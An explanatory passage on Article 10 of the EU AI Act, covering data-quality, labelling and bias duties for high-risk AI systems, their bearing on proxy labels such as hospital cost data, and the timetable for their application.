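EU law also covers label quality in high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Article 10 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors" and complete in view of the system's purpose. Its rules on data management cover annotation, labelling and cleaning. Developers must also state what they assume the data measure, examine the data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

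Article 10's reference to purpose matters for proxy labels. If the hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was meant to find the patients in greatest need, then on a natural reading of the article, accurate cost records would not be enough. The article doesn't set a maximum error rate or prescribe a detection method. Ceccon and colleagues note that the law doesn't specify how developers should show that they have made enough effort to find and reduce bias.

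The Act originally made these duties apply from August 2, 2026 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and a year later to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2, 2027 for the first group and August 2, 2028 for the second. As of December 2026, Article 10 does not yet apply to AI in regulated products on either timetable. It has applied to hiring and credit scoring since August, unless the postponement was adopted.
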